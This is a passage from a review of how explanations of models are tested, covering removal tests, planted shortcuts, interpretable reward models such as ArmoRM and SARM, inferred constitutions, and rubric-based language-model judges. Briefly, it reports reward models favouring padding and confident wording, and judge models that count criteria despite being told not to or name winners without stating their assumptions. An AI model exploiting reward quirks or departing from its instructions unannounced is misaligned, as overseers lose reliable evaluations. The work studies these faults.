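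The formula suggests, however, that the original model does depend on the 12 uninformative features. The shared disturbance is much larger than the signal, so a linear model fitted to all 16 features will use those 12 to cancel it out, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up background noise. A retrained model can manage without them because the four informative features together are enough to cancel the disturbance. The test without retraining therefore came closer to describing the original model, while ROAR showed what a model could learn from the data.

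ROAR may also favour explanations with smoother maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that its own method did slightly worse than methods with smoother maps, and that smoothing its map removed the difference. A likely reason is that removing a whole patch leaves no neighbouring pixels that a new network could use to recover the missing information.

### Removal tests on current language models

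Retraining a large language model for every explanation method would take far too much computation, so researchers have tried milder changes to the input instead. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. Two tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, set some of these lists to zero at random and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. A word's score is the probability that its list is kept in Soft-NS, which tests sufficiency, or removed in Soft-NC, which tests comprehensiveness.

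Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design rewards methods that give high scores to many words. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the test kept an average of 80 words when it used random scores and 18 when it used Integrated Gradients. Random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089, because the model saw more of the review.

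To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words on average. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 average 0.53, but their square roots, 0.5 and 0.9, average 0.7. Taking square roots therefore makes the test keep more words without changing their ranking. The tester repeats this for target shares from 5% to 95%.

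Huang and Chan compared eight methods, including their own, Grad-ELLM, on two open models and five datasets. All eight beat random scores on average for sufficiency, with no clear winner. For comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM came first on both models, but random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the sufficiency test kept, or the comprehensiveness test removed, more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the result is awkward for users, who tend to look only at the few highest-scoring words. The altered input may also still be unfamiliar to the model, since normal text never contains a word made of zeros.

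Removing whole sentences still leaves a readable prompt. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of one-sentence facts and asked them to write short biographies using only those facts. The researchers then used an explanation method to select the facts behind a given sentence in the biography. They ran the model again with only the selected facts, and then with only the others. They measured how well each new output supported the original sentence and subtracted the second result from the first, so a higher score is better.

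One explanation came from a surrogate, a small separate model that learns from examples which prompts and responses go together. Another came from asking the language model to score the facts. The table gives the gaps in whether the new biography implies the original sentence and in how likely the language model would be to write that exact sentence.

| Explanation | Llama 3.1 8B, implication | Gemma 2 9B, implication | Llama 3.1 8B, likelihood | Gemma 2 9B, likelihood |
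|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

Rezaee and colleagues conclude that their surrogate explains the models better than the models explain themselves. Their results support this for Llama on both measures, but for Gemma only on likelihood. Gemma's own explanations did better on implication, which the researchers treat as the main measure. The adapted LIME beat the surrogate throughout, but it can need 1,000 queries to the language model for each prompt. The surrogate needs none after training, so an auditor who pays for every query might prefer it.

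The comparison has the problem that Huang and Chan identified, because the methods could select different numbers of facts. On the likelihood measure, an explanation that selected every fact would get a perfect gap of 1. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how many facts each method selected.

### Training a model for the test

The AI company Guide Labs takes a different approach to unfamiliar inputs, which is to train the model on the kind of damage that the test will use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call scores faithful for a given family of interventions if they meet two conditions:

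- **Agreement:** the change in output that the scores predict is within a set tolerance of the change that the intervention causes.
- **Validity:** the model's training included interventions of that kind.

Under this definition, a removal test on an ordinary language model fails regardless of the feature scores, because the model never learned to handle missing words.

The company built an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. In training, the developers hide random words behind a mask symbol and the model learns to fill them in, so a masked word is a familiar input. They also make the model pass its internal state through a layer of concepts before it produces each word. About 33,000 of the concepts have labels, which a separate system attached to passages of the training text. Roughly three times as many have no labels, and the model learns them for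 itself. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Each concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed effect on that word. The model adds up these contributions itself, so, as with the reply scorer, nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

The exactness applies only to this last step. The layers that decide which concepts to activate are still an ordinary neural network, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A label may also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also holds hidden information about gender, so its contribution would be numerically correct but a reader would misunderstand it. In the finished base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the terms in the sum. This includes unlabelled concepts, so it overstates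 how much of an output a person could interpret.

An early failure supports the validity condition. The sum was already exact after the main stage of training, so pushing the model's internal state towards a concept should have produced text about that concept. But roughly a third of concepts never became active however hard the developers pushed, and the quality of the text suffered. The developers attributed this to the lack of such pushes in training. Adding them to a later stage of training mainly improved quality. In a matched comparison, the average quality rating rose from 0.989 to 1.139 out of 2, while the rating for how strongly the concept appeared rose only from 1.208 to 1.244.

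Scores for input words are a harder case. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in output when a mask replaces it, but they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The score and the change in output can differ even in a model that handles masks perfectly. In the smooth version of the first alarm, for example, masking one signal doesn't change the output, yet each signal scores 1/2. The path from the mask to the real word also passes through states that never occur in training. If the model has seen masks in training, it is meaningful to test whether the scores match the effects of masking, but that test is still needed.

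It is hard to tell how much the concept layer reduces performance. Across seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, about 6 points below the average of six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 12 points below five comparable models. The comparison models used different data, and their base versions used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concept layer may explain little of the gap.

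Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer. Models with the layer improved at least as fast with more computing power as those without it, which is evidence against a penalty that grows with size. But the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and so makes the improvement look steeper. The exact penalty at 8 billion parameters therefore remains unknown from these experiments.

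### Tests with known answers

When a method does badly on any of these tests, the problem may be the method or the test itself. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tried to remove that doubt by setting up tests where they knew all or part of the right answer in advance.

The simplest test is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels. An explanation that looks the same afterwards can't depend on what the network learned. Plain gradients passed. Guided Backprop, which alters gradients to produce sharper pictures, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Its pictures look convincing because they trace the edges of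 objects, which are in the photograph whatever the network does with it. An explanation that passes can still be wrong about the model, since these checks only show that it changes when the model does.

In a stricter test, Zhou, Booth and colleagues altered datasets so that a model could do well only by using a feature they had added (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2022). Suppose a tester randomly assigns one of two labels to each photograph, then adds a watermark to every photograph with the first label. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the label, so a network that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time on new images. A network that is right 95% of the time must be using the watermark. This avoids the problem with Hooker and colleagues' 16 features, where knowing how the data arose wasn't enough to know what the model used. Zhou and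 colleagues found deficiencies in all three kinds of explanation they tested: maps of important pixels, selected passages of text, and attention.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did something similar for text in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022). They added artificial words to some training examples so that the words revealed the label. In the easiest case a single word was enough, while in harder cases the label depended on the context or on the order of two words. They then checked whether each method ranked the planted words at the top. Some popular versions of standard methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. For BERT, the very basic method of scoring each word by the size of its gradient worked remarkably well. The ranking of methods differed between BERT and an older type of network, so success on one model didn't guarantee success on another.

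In these tests the experimenters know what to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. For *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted artefacts, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal the artefact to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for blur, which has no obvious location to highlight. Feature scores also sometimes pointed to an artefact when the model didn't rely on it. An auditor could therefore miss a real fault or report one that didn't exist.

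Planted words and watermarks are features, and many explanations concern broader concepts, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, which nobody can simply delete. The CEBaB benchmark, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2022, gets round this with human editors. They rewrote about 2,300 real restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as food, service, noise or ambience, and left the rest alone as far as possible. The effect of a concept on a model is then

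effect = output for the edited review − output for the original

If a model predicts four stars for the original review and two after an edit that makes the service bad, the effect is −2, and an explanation that predicted −1.5 would be off by 0.5. Because the known answer is a change in the model's output, the test works on any model that can read the reviews, and the edited reviews are natural English. Established methods often did no better than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two. The measured effect depends on how the editors change the reviews, though, because adding a complaint about service may also make the whole review sound angrier.

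The biographies in Rezaee and colleagues' study provide a weaker version of this test for newer models. Because the prompt supplies the facts, a program can guess the source of each sentence by matching its wording to those facts. The program doesn't use the language model, yet its likelihood gap was 0.725 on both models, well above every other explanation in the table. The match is only a good guess at the cause, because a model may have learned some of the facts in training. Plunkett and colleagues could be more certain of the cause because they trained preferences into language models, but they used those preferences to check the models' statements about themselves rather than feature scores.

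### What each kind of test can establish

Removal tests work on the model that people actually use, and they don't require knowing the correct scores beforehand. But a poor result has several possible causes, and a good result may only mean that the explanation method and the test damage the input in similar ways. The tests are most convincing when the changed input is one the model could plausibly receive, such as an edited review or a prompt with one fact missing.

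Planted causes make errors much easier to identify, but the models used in these tests are unusual. A watermark that determines the label is a stronger and simpler cue than most cues a deployed model uses, and training a model to depend on it may change how the rest of the model works. A method that finds the watermark may still miss a slight preference spread over hundreds of words. Planted tests are therefore better for rejecting methods than for approving them, because there is little reason to trust a method to find a cue that affects only a few cases if it misses one that decides them all.

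## Reward models that weigh named objectives

Most of the methods tested so far estimate scores for a model that wasn't built to provide them. The alternative is to build a model whose output is a weighted sum, so that the weights in the explanation are the ones the model uses. Several groups have done this for reward models. Errors in a reward model spread to language models, because developers train language models to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

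### Rudin's case for built-in weights

The best-known argument for this approach comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that every post hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model completely would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

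An explanation can also predict decisions well and still name the wrong factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, so race may have mattered in ProPublica's model only because it was correlated with effects of age and criminal history that the model missed.

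An interpretable model, which is its own explanation, has neither problem. Rudin reports little difference in accuracy between interpretable models and black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features, although the usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. In predicting reoffending, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore proposes, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises it, that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

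The claim that explanations must be wrong is overstated, since a summary can leave things out without stating anything false. The rest of the argument is strong, but it depends on the features being meaningful. Unlike an applicant's age, which anyone can check, the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply isn't in any record, so a network has to estimate it before it can be weighed.

### ArmoRM

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that works in two stages. First, a language model with 8 billion parameters reads a prompt and a reply and predicts ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Then a smaller *gating network* reads only the prompt and sets a weight for each objective. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The score of reply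 y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

where gᵢ is the weight of objective i and r′ᵢ is its predicted rating after a correction for length. The gating network learns its weights from data on which of two replies people preferred. Safety can therefore count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with mathematics. This also means that there is no single answer to the question of how much weight ArmoRM gives to safety.

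The developers hoped that the weights would reveal the model's faults. If 40% of a score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer could see the bias and change the weights to remove it. ArmoRM was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model it was built from, scoring 89.0 against 83.6 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3.

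The correction for length shows why the weights alone can mislead. Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity, so a developer who put all the weight on helpfulness would still have rewarded long replies. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each objective:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity)

Suppose the gating network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness a weight of 0.3, and their verbosity penalties λ are 0.5 and 0.2. The score is then 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × correctness − 0.41 × verbosity. Someone who sees only the gating weights would miss the verbosity term. The developers chose the penalties so that the correlation with verbosity was zero on one reference dataset, but it may not be zero on other kinds of prompt.

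### Exact sums with the wrong labels

ArmoRM resembles a *concept bottleneck model*, in which one network scores an input for named concepts and a second network predicts the answer from those scores alone. Researchers have studied these models for longer, mostly on images, and have found that a concept's score often contains information its name doesn't suggest, which they call *leakage*.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed. Both concepts were always false, so they couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared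 with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores were probabilities rather than yes/no answers, and they varied with the shape of the digit. The first network was not trained to pass on this information, since its training had finished before the second task began.

Leakage can distort the weights as well as the labels. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the concept model had named units for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept model scored 0.999, because its two named units also carried information about the third fact. The concept importances the researchers read off the model didn't match those in the true rule. Adding a spare unit for the missing fact didn't fix this,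 and making the concept scores uncorrelated didn't solve the problem in a further experiment.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input and still meet the requirement. The extra information also undermines interventions, because changing the unit for one concept may change other information too. Almudévar and colleagues propose penalizing any information in a unit beyond its concept.

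Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal leakage, because leakage tends to raise accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to predict that the person was male. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) detects leakage by calculating the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the model does better, it must be using other information. Another test is to shuffle the concepts. A model that relied on their meaning should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still finds strong leakage in an established model that learns concepts without human labels, but reports no sign of it in its own model.

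*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can't pass on anything outside its list will be inaccurate. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. With suitable training, a leaky model can still respond correctly when a person corrects its concepts. This is a good defence of leaky models as tools, but it doesn't make their weights faithful, because a unit's weight applies to everything the unit contains.

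ArmoRM's predicted ratings are continuous scores from a network, the kind that leaked in these experiments. Any leakage in ArmoRM would be hard to measure, because the tests need the true value of each concept, and for helpfulness there are only people's ratings, which may themselves favour long replies.

### Routing weights and contributions

ArmoRM's developers needed datasets with a separate rating for each objective, which are expensive to collect. Another type of reward model learns its components from ordinary data on which of two replies people preferred. It contains several *experts*, which score replies, and a *router*, which sets how much each expert counts for a given prompt. Researchers call this design a mixture of experts. The final reward is

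r(x, y) = Σ πₖ(x) · rₖ(x, y)

where πₖ(x) is the routing weight of expert k and rₖ(x, y) is that expert's score for the reply. The experts have no names, so someone has to work out what each one does. An earlier method was to look at the prompts for which an expert had the highest routing weight.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, point out that this shows which prompts an expert receives, not how it scores the replies. Two of the 20 experts in their model of Reddit preferences deal with legal questions. One gives high scores to replies that cite statutes, and the other to assertive advice on how to escalate a dispute. Their prompts alone might make them look interchangeable. Wang and colleagues therefore use the *contribution contrast*, which for replies y₁ and y₂ is

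Δcₖ = πₖ(x) · [rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)]

This is the expert's contribution to the first reply's lead, and all the experts' contributions add up to that lead. An expert with a low weight can make the largest contribution, as with helpfulness in the reply scorer.

To compare the two approaches, Wang and colleagues ranked pairs of Reddit replies in three ways for each expert and examined the highest-ranked pairs, using cutoffs from 1% to 10%. They checked how often the expert chose the same reply as the full model, and how often removing the expert changed the full model's choice. All three rows come from the same trained model.

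| Pairs ranked by | Expert agrees with full model | Removing expert changes verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Difference in the expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Contribution is clearly the best guide to which way the verdict went, but the flip rate in the last column is low in every row. When an expert is removed, the other experts decide the verdict together, so a flip rate of 8% means that they would have chosen the same reply in about 92% of cases. The expert supported the verdict in these pairs, which supposedly show its role most clearly, but the verdict rarely depended on it. A large contribution is therefore not enough to show that an expert decided a case.

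High agreement is also easier to achieve than it seems. Ranking by contribution favours pairs where one expert dominates the sum, and that expert is likely to agree with the total. Experts that behave alike will also agree with it. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the terms that make experts differ, the experts became almost identical, agreement rose to 99.79%, and the flip rate fell to 0.02%.

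Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found an even wider gap between contribution and effect inside ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork. Each model's final score can be written as an exact sum of contributions from the network's layers. Nadaf ranked 64 parts of each network by their contribution, then swapped each part's activity between the preferred and the rejected reply to see how much the score changed. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork. For one pair of replies, the last layer contributed most, but swapping part of the first layer had the largest effect, since every later layer builds on it. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations are unreliable, but the results show that an exact sum can be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes one of its parts.

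### Labels written after training

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable idea. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one into a reward model called SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of the active features. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the test, against 66.5 for ArmoRM and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. This result, like ArmoRM's, supports Rudin's view that built-in weights need not reduce accuracy.

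The sum is exact, as it is in Steerling-8B's last step, but the labels are guesses that GPT-4o made after training from passages that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", yet its example passages include a routine closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. If the feature partly detects polite endings, some of the reward SARM gives under that label is for politeness.

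Zhang and colleagues tested their control over the model by multiplying the weight of a safety-related feature. Scores rose for good replies to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else. But changing a weight can only affect replies that activate the feature, so the test shows where the feature is active rather than what it means. A feature that detected the stock wording of refusals might well produce the same result.

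Wang and colleagues tested the labels more directly by asking a language model whether new examples fitted each label. They then compared its answers with the features' actual values. On Reddit data, the rank correlation was 0.16 for SARM and a modest 0.42 for experts labelled by contribution contrast. They ran SARM only once and were comparing it with their own method.

### Planted preferences

With most reward models, nobody knows the true weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, created 60 artificial users with known preferences to see whether their method could recover them. It models the reward for user u as

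rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and reply, and V is a small set of reward components. All users share V and the weights w̄, and δᵤ is how much user u's weights differ from w̄.

The method predicted choices well. In one run, each user's fitted preferences correctly predicted about 91% of that user's new choices, while a single set of preferences for everyone correctly predicted about 52%. But Eldagla and colleagues found that for about half of the users, the fitted preferences were closer to someone else's planted preferences than to the user's own. Good predictions therefore didn't guarantee that the method had found the right preferences. On two datasets from real people, the individual terms made no measurable difference to accuracy, so either those people's preferences vary little in ways this method can represent or the data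 were too sparse to show the variation.

The weights on individual components have a more basic problem, which the reply scorer can illustrate. Its formula, 0.8 × safety + 0.2 × helpfulness, is equal to

0.5 × (safety + helpfulness) + 0.3 × (safety − helpfulness)

Both versions give every reply the same score, but the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in one and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other. ArmoRM avoids this ambiguity because its developers fixed the objectives in advance. A method that learns its own components can't avoid it, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the combined result, which is the same in every version.

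That result is also difficult to name. The researchers compared it with directions for concepts such as confidence. They obtained each direction from pairs of texts that a language model had written to differ in that concept. When two language models wrote the texts from identical prompts, the two directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67 across six concepts, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For repetition, the similarity was −0.25. A reader could therefore conclude that a reward model favours repetition or penalises it, depending on which language model wrote the examples.

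### Rewriting the reply

One way to check a label is to change the property it names and see whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model preferred one reply to another. For each explanation, such as "breaks the task into steps", another model adds the behaviour to the losing reply and removes it from the winning one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower it.

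Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of RewardExplainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of those from a fixed list of attributes. RewardExplainer had an advantage because it had learned from the results of similar tests. Its explanations correctly predicted which reply the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time, so many that predicted correctly still failed under intervention.

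Some failures may come from the rewriting, since removing the steps may also make a reply shorter or less clear. The tests also check only the direction of the change in score. A behaviour that raises the score slightly passes as easily as one that decides the comparison, so the results can't confirm a set of weights.

The explanations still helped somewhat with repairs. He and colleagues found that one reward model favored six suspicious features, including padding and confident wording, and retrained it on examples where the worse reply had those features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for only about 2.5 points of the improvement.

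## Written principles and rubrics as explanations of verdicts

A reward model like ArmoRM combines its objectives with a formula that anyone who has the model can inspect. Many developers instead write a list of principles or a grading rubric and ask a language model to apply it. The list or rubric is easy to read, but it may not fully explain a verdict, because it usually has no weights and the model that applies it may have preferences of its own.

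### Deriving principles from choices

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the usual human feedback with a list of principles (the constitution). A language model criticises and revises its own replies according to these principles. It then uses them to choose between pairs of replies, for example picking the one that reveals no personal information, and its choices become training data.

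Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They started with recorded choices between pairs of replies and looked for principles that would let a language model reproduce them. If p stands for the recorded choices and p(c) for the model's choices when it follows constitution c, the aim is to find

the c that maximises agreement(p, p(c)), with at most n principles in c

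A language model first proposes principles that might explain the choice in each pair. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the method keeps those that apply often enough and are right more often than wrong.

On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. It already shared most of the preferences, so its high agreement is weak evidence about the principles. The researchers therefore reversed every recorded choice and derived new constitutions from the results. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, so written principles can change a model's verdicts a great deal. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same constitutions, did no better than chance.

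### The executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. They divide the work into three roles:

- The **discoverer** proposes principles.
- The **annotator** applies each principle to each pair of replies and votes for one reply or marks the principle as not applicable.
- The **executor** turns the principles or the votes into a verdict.

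Suppose a constitution has three principles, which favor accuracy, brevity and the use of lists. Reply A is more accurate, while reply B is shorter and contains a list. An executor that counts how many principles favor each reply picks B. One that follows only the most reliable principle picks A, if that principle is accuracy. A language model might pick either, and a reader couldn't predict which from the constitution.

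Clifford and colleagues tested five executors on three datasets of preferences between replies (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), with six language models. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and model, for choices not used to derive the principles. "Refined" principles come from an improved method described below.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
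|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Combination of many decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote disagreed in more than a quarter of cases, although both used the same list. The language model was also more accurate. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it fills gaps in the list with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy does not come from the principles. The results for DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval fit this explanation well. At least half of the 30 principles it derived from that dataset applied to none of the test pairs. A majority vote on all 30 was right 61.7% of the time, but DeepSeek with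 the same list was right 68.0% of the time, the best result of the six models on that dataset.

The refined method drops principles that rarely apply or often mislead, and rewrites middling ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. Many of the rewritten principles include exceptions, such as preferring complete information unless the detail obscures accuracy. These exceptions settle some conflicts between principles in advance, which may be why agreement rose to 78.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With refined principles, the majority vote was almost as accurate as the language model, so an auditor could use it with little loss of accuracy and know exactly how the votes produced each verdict.

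The single decision tree did worst. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints, so a tree small enough to read has to leave out most of the principles.

The votes also depend on the model. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they voted for the same reply 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. A single model that applied the same principles twice gave the same vote both times in 80.5% of cases. Most of the disagreement between models may therefore be inconsistency within each model, with only about eight points coming from differences in how they interpret the principles. Part of that gap is due to GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, without which the average for the original principles is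 about 75%. Still, about one vote in five changes when the same model repeats it, which makes the votes a poor basis for explaining any single verdict.

### Accurate reconstruction, different principles

A constitution that reproduced every choice might still not contain the reasons for those choices. Clifford and colleagues compared two constitutions derived from the same PRISM data. DeepSeek's correctly predicted 65.7% of new choices, and GPT-4o-mini's 66.0%. DeepSeek's favours replies that show understanding of the user's concern and attend to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's favours replies that invite the user to say more or give practical advice on matters such as cash flow. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either as an account of what people wanted.

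The same problem arises with the lender whose decisions track both postcode and income. Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. The people choosing may like numbered lists, or they may like well-organised answers, which often contain them. To find out, a researcher would have to add or remove the lists, much as RewardExplainer's tests do, and ask the same people to choose again. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn that their method can't show which principles the original annotators used.

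When the judge is a language model, a tester can change the principles themselves. *MedConstBench* (2026) measured how ten models handled questions of medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for autonomy and justice changed most. Beneficence hardly changed, because the models already scored close to the maximum on it. Writing a principle down can thus have little effect because the model already follows it, and the model would still follow it if it were deleted from the constitution. The effect of a principle's wording therefore doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to the value.

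### Rubrics that leave the winner open

Rubrics have the same gap when their criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two options and mentions cost, which satisfies two criteria. Reply B briefly recommends a single option, which satisfies the other two. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin, so a rubric that permits both sets of weights doesn't support either verdict.

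Pan and colleagues detect such cases by checking every set of weights that the rubric permits. Let xₖ be the first reply's score on criterion k minus the second's. They calculate the smallest and largest possible values of

Σ wₖxₖ

If both ends of the range are positive, the first reply wins under any permitted weights, and if both are negative, the second does. Otherwise the rubric does not determine the winner, as in the campus example, where the range runs from −0.40 to 0.40. If the rubric requires only that every weight be positive, a reply is sure to win only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

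They then tested whether language models would recognise open cases. They gave six open models the exact result on each of five criteria, so that the models didn't have to judge any text, and told them not to invent weights or count criteria. All six handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. The researchers repeated the test with the replies in the opposite order. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same reply both times, that reply won on more criteria, so the choices matched the counting that the instructions had forbidden.

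These models had their reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning on, three models made 2 such errors in 9,720 judgments on a similar test. But reasoning can't supply a weight that the rubric lacks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged real text using a rubric with no rule for conflicts, and it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflict trials. In 119 of those, it didn't state the assumption that made one reply better, so a reader couldn't tell how it got from the rubric to the verdict.

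Even with a clear rule, the verdict depends on how the judge scores each criterion. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of replies for which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, and told the judge models to name no winner when there was a conflict. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Every winner followed correctly from the model's own scores, so the models had applied the rule, but their scores showed no conflict where the people had found one.

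How well the rule matches a person's verdicts also depends on whose scores it uses. It contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to their own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of three other people. The low figure for people's own scores doesn't prove that they chose using the criteria, because someone who already prefers a reply may give it higher scores on every criterion.

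A judge's verdicts may also depart from its criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much of the variation in overall verdicts those scores can explain under any weighting, including weightings in which criteria interact. The share ranges from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper attributes the rest to factors outside the rubric, though some of it could be random.

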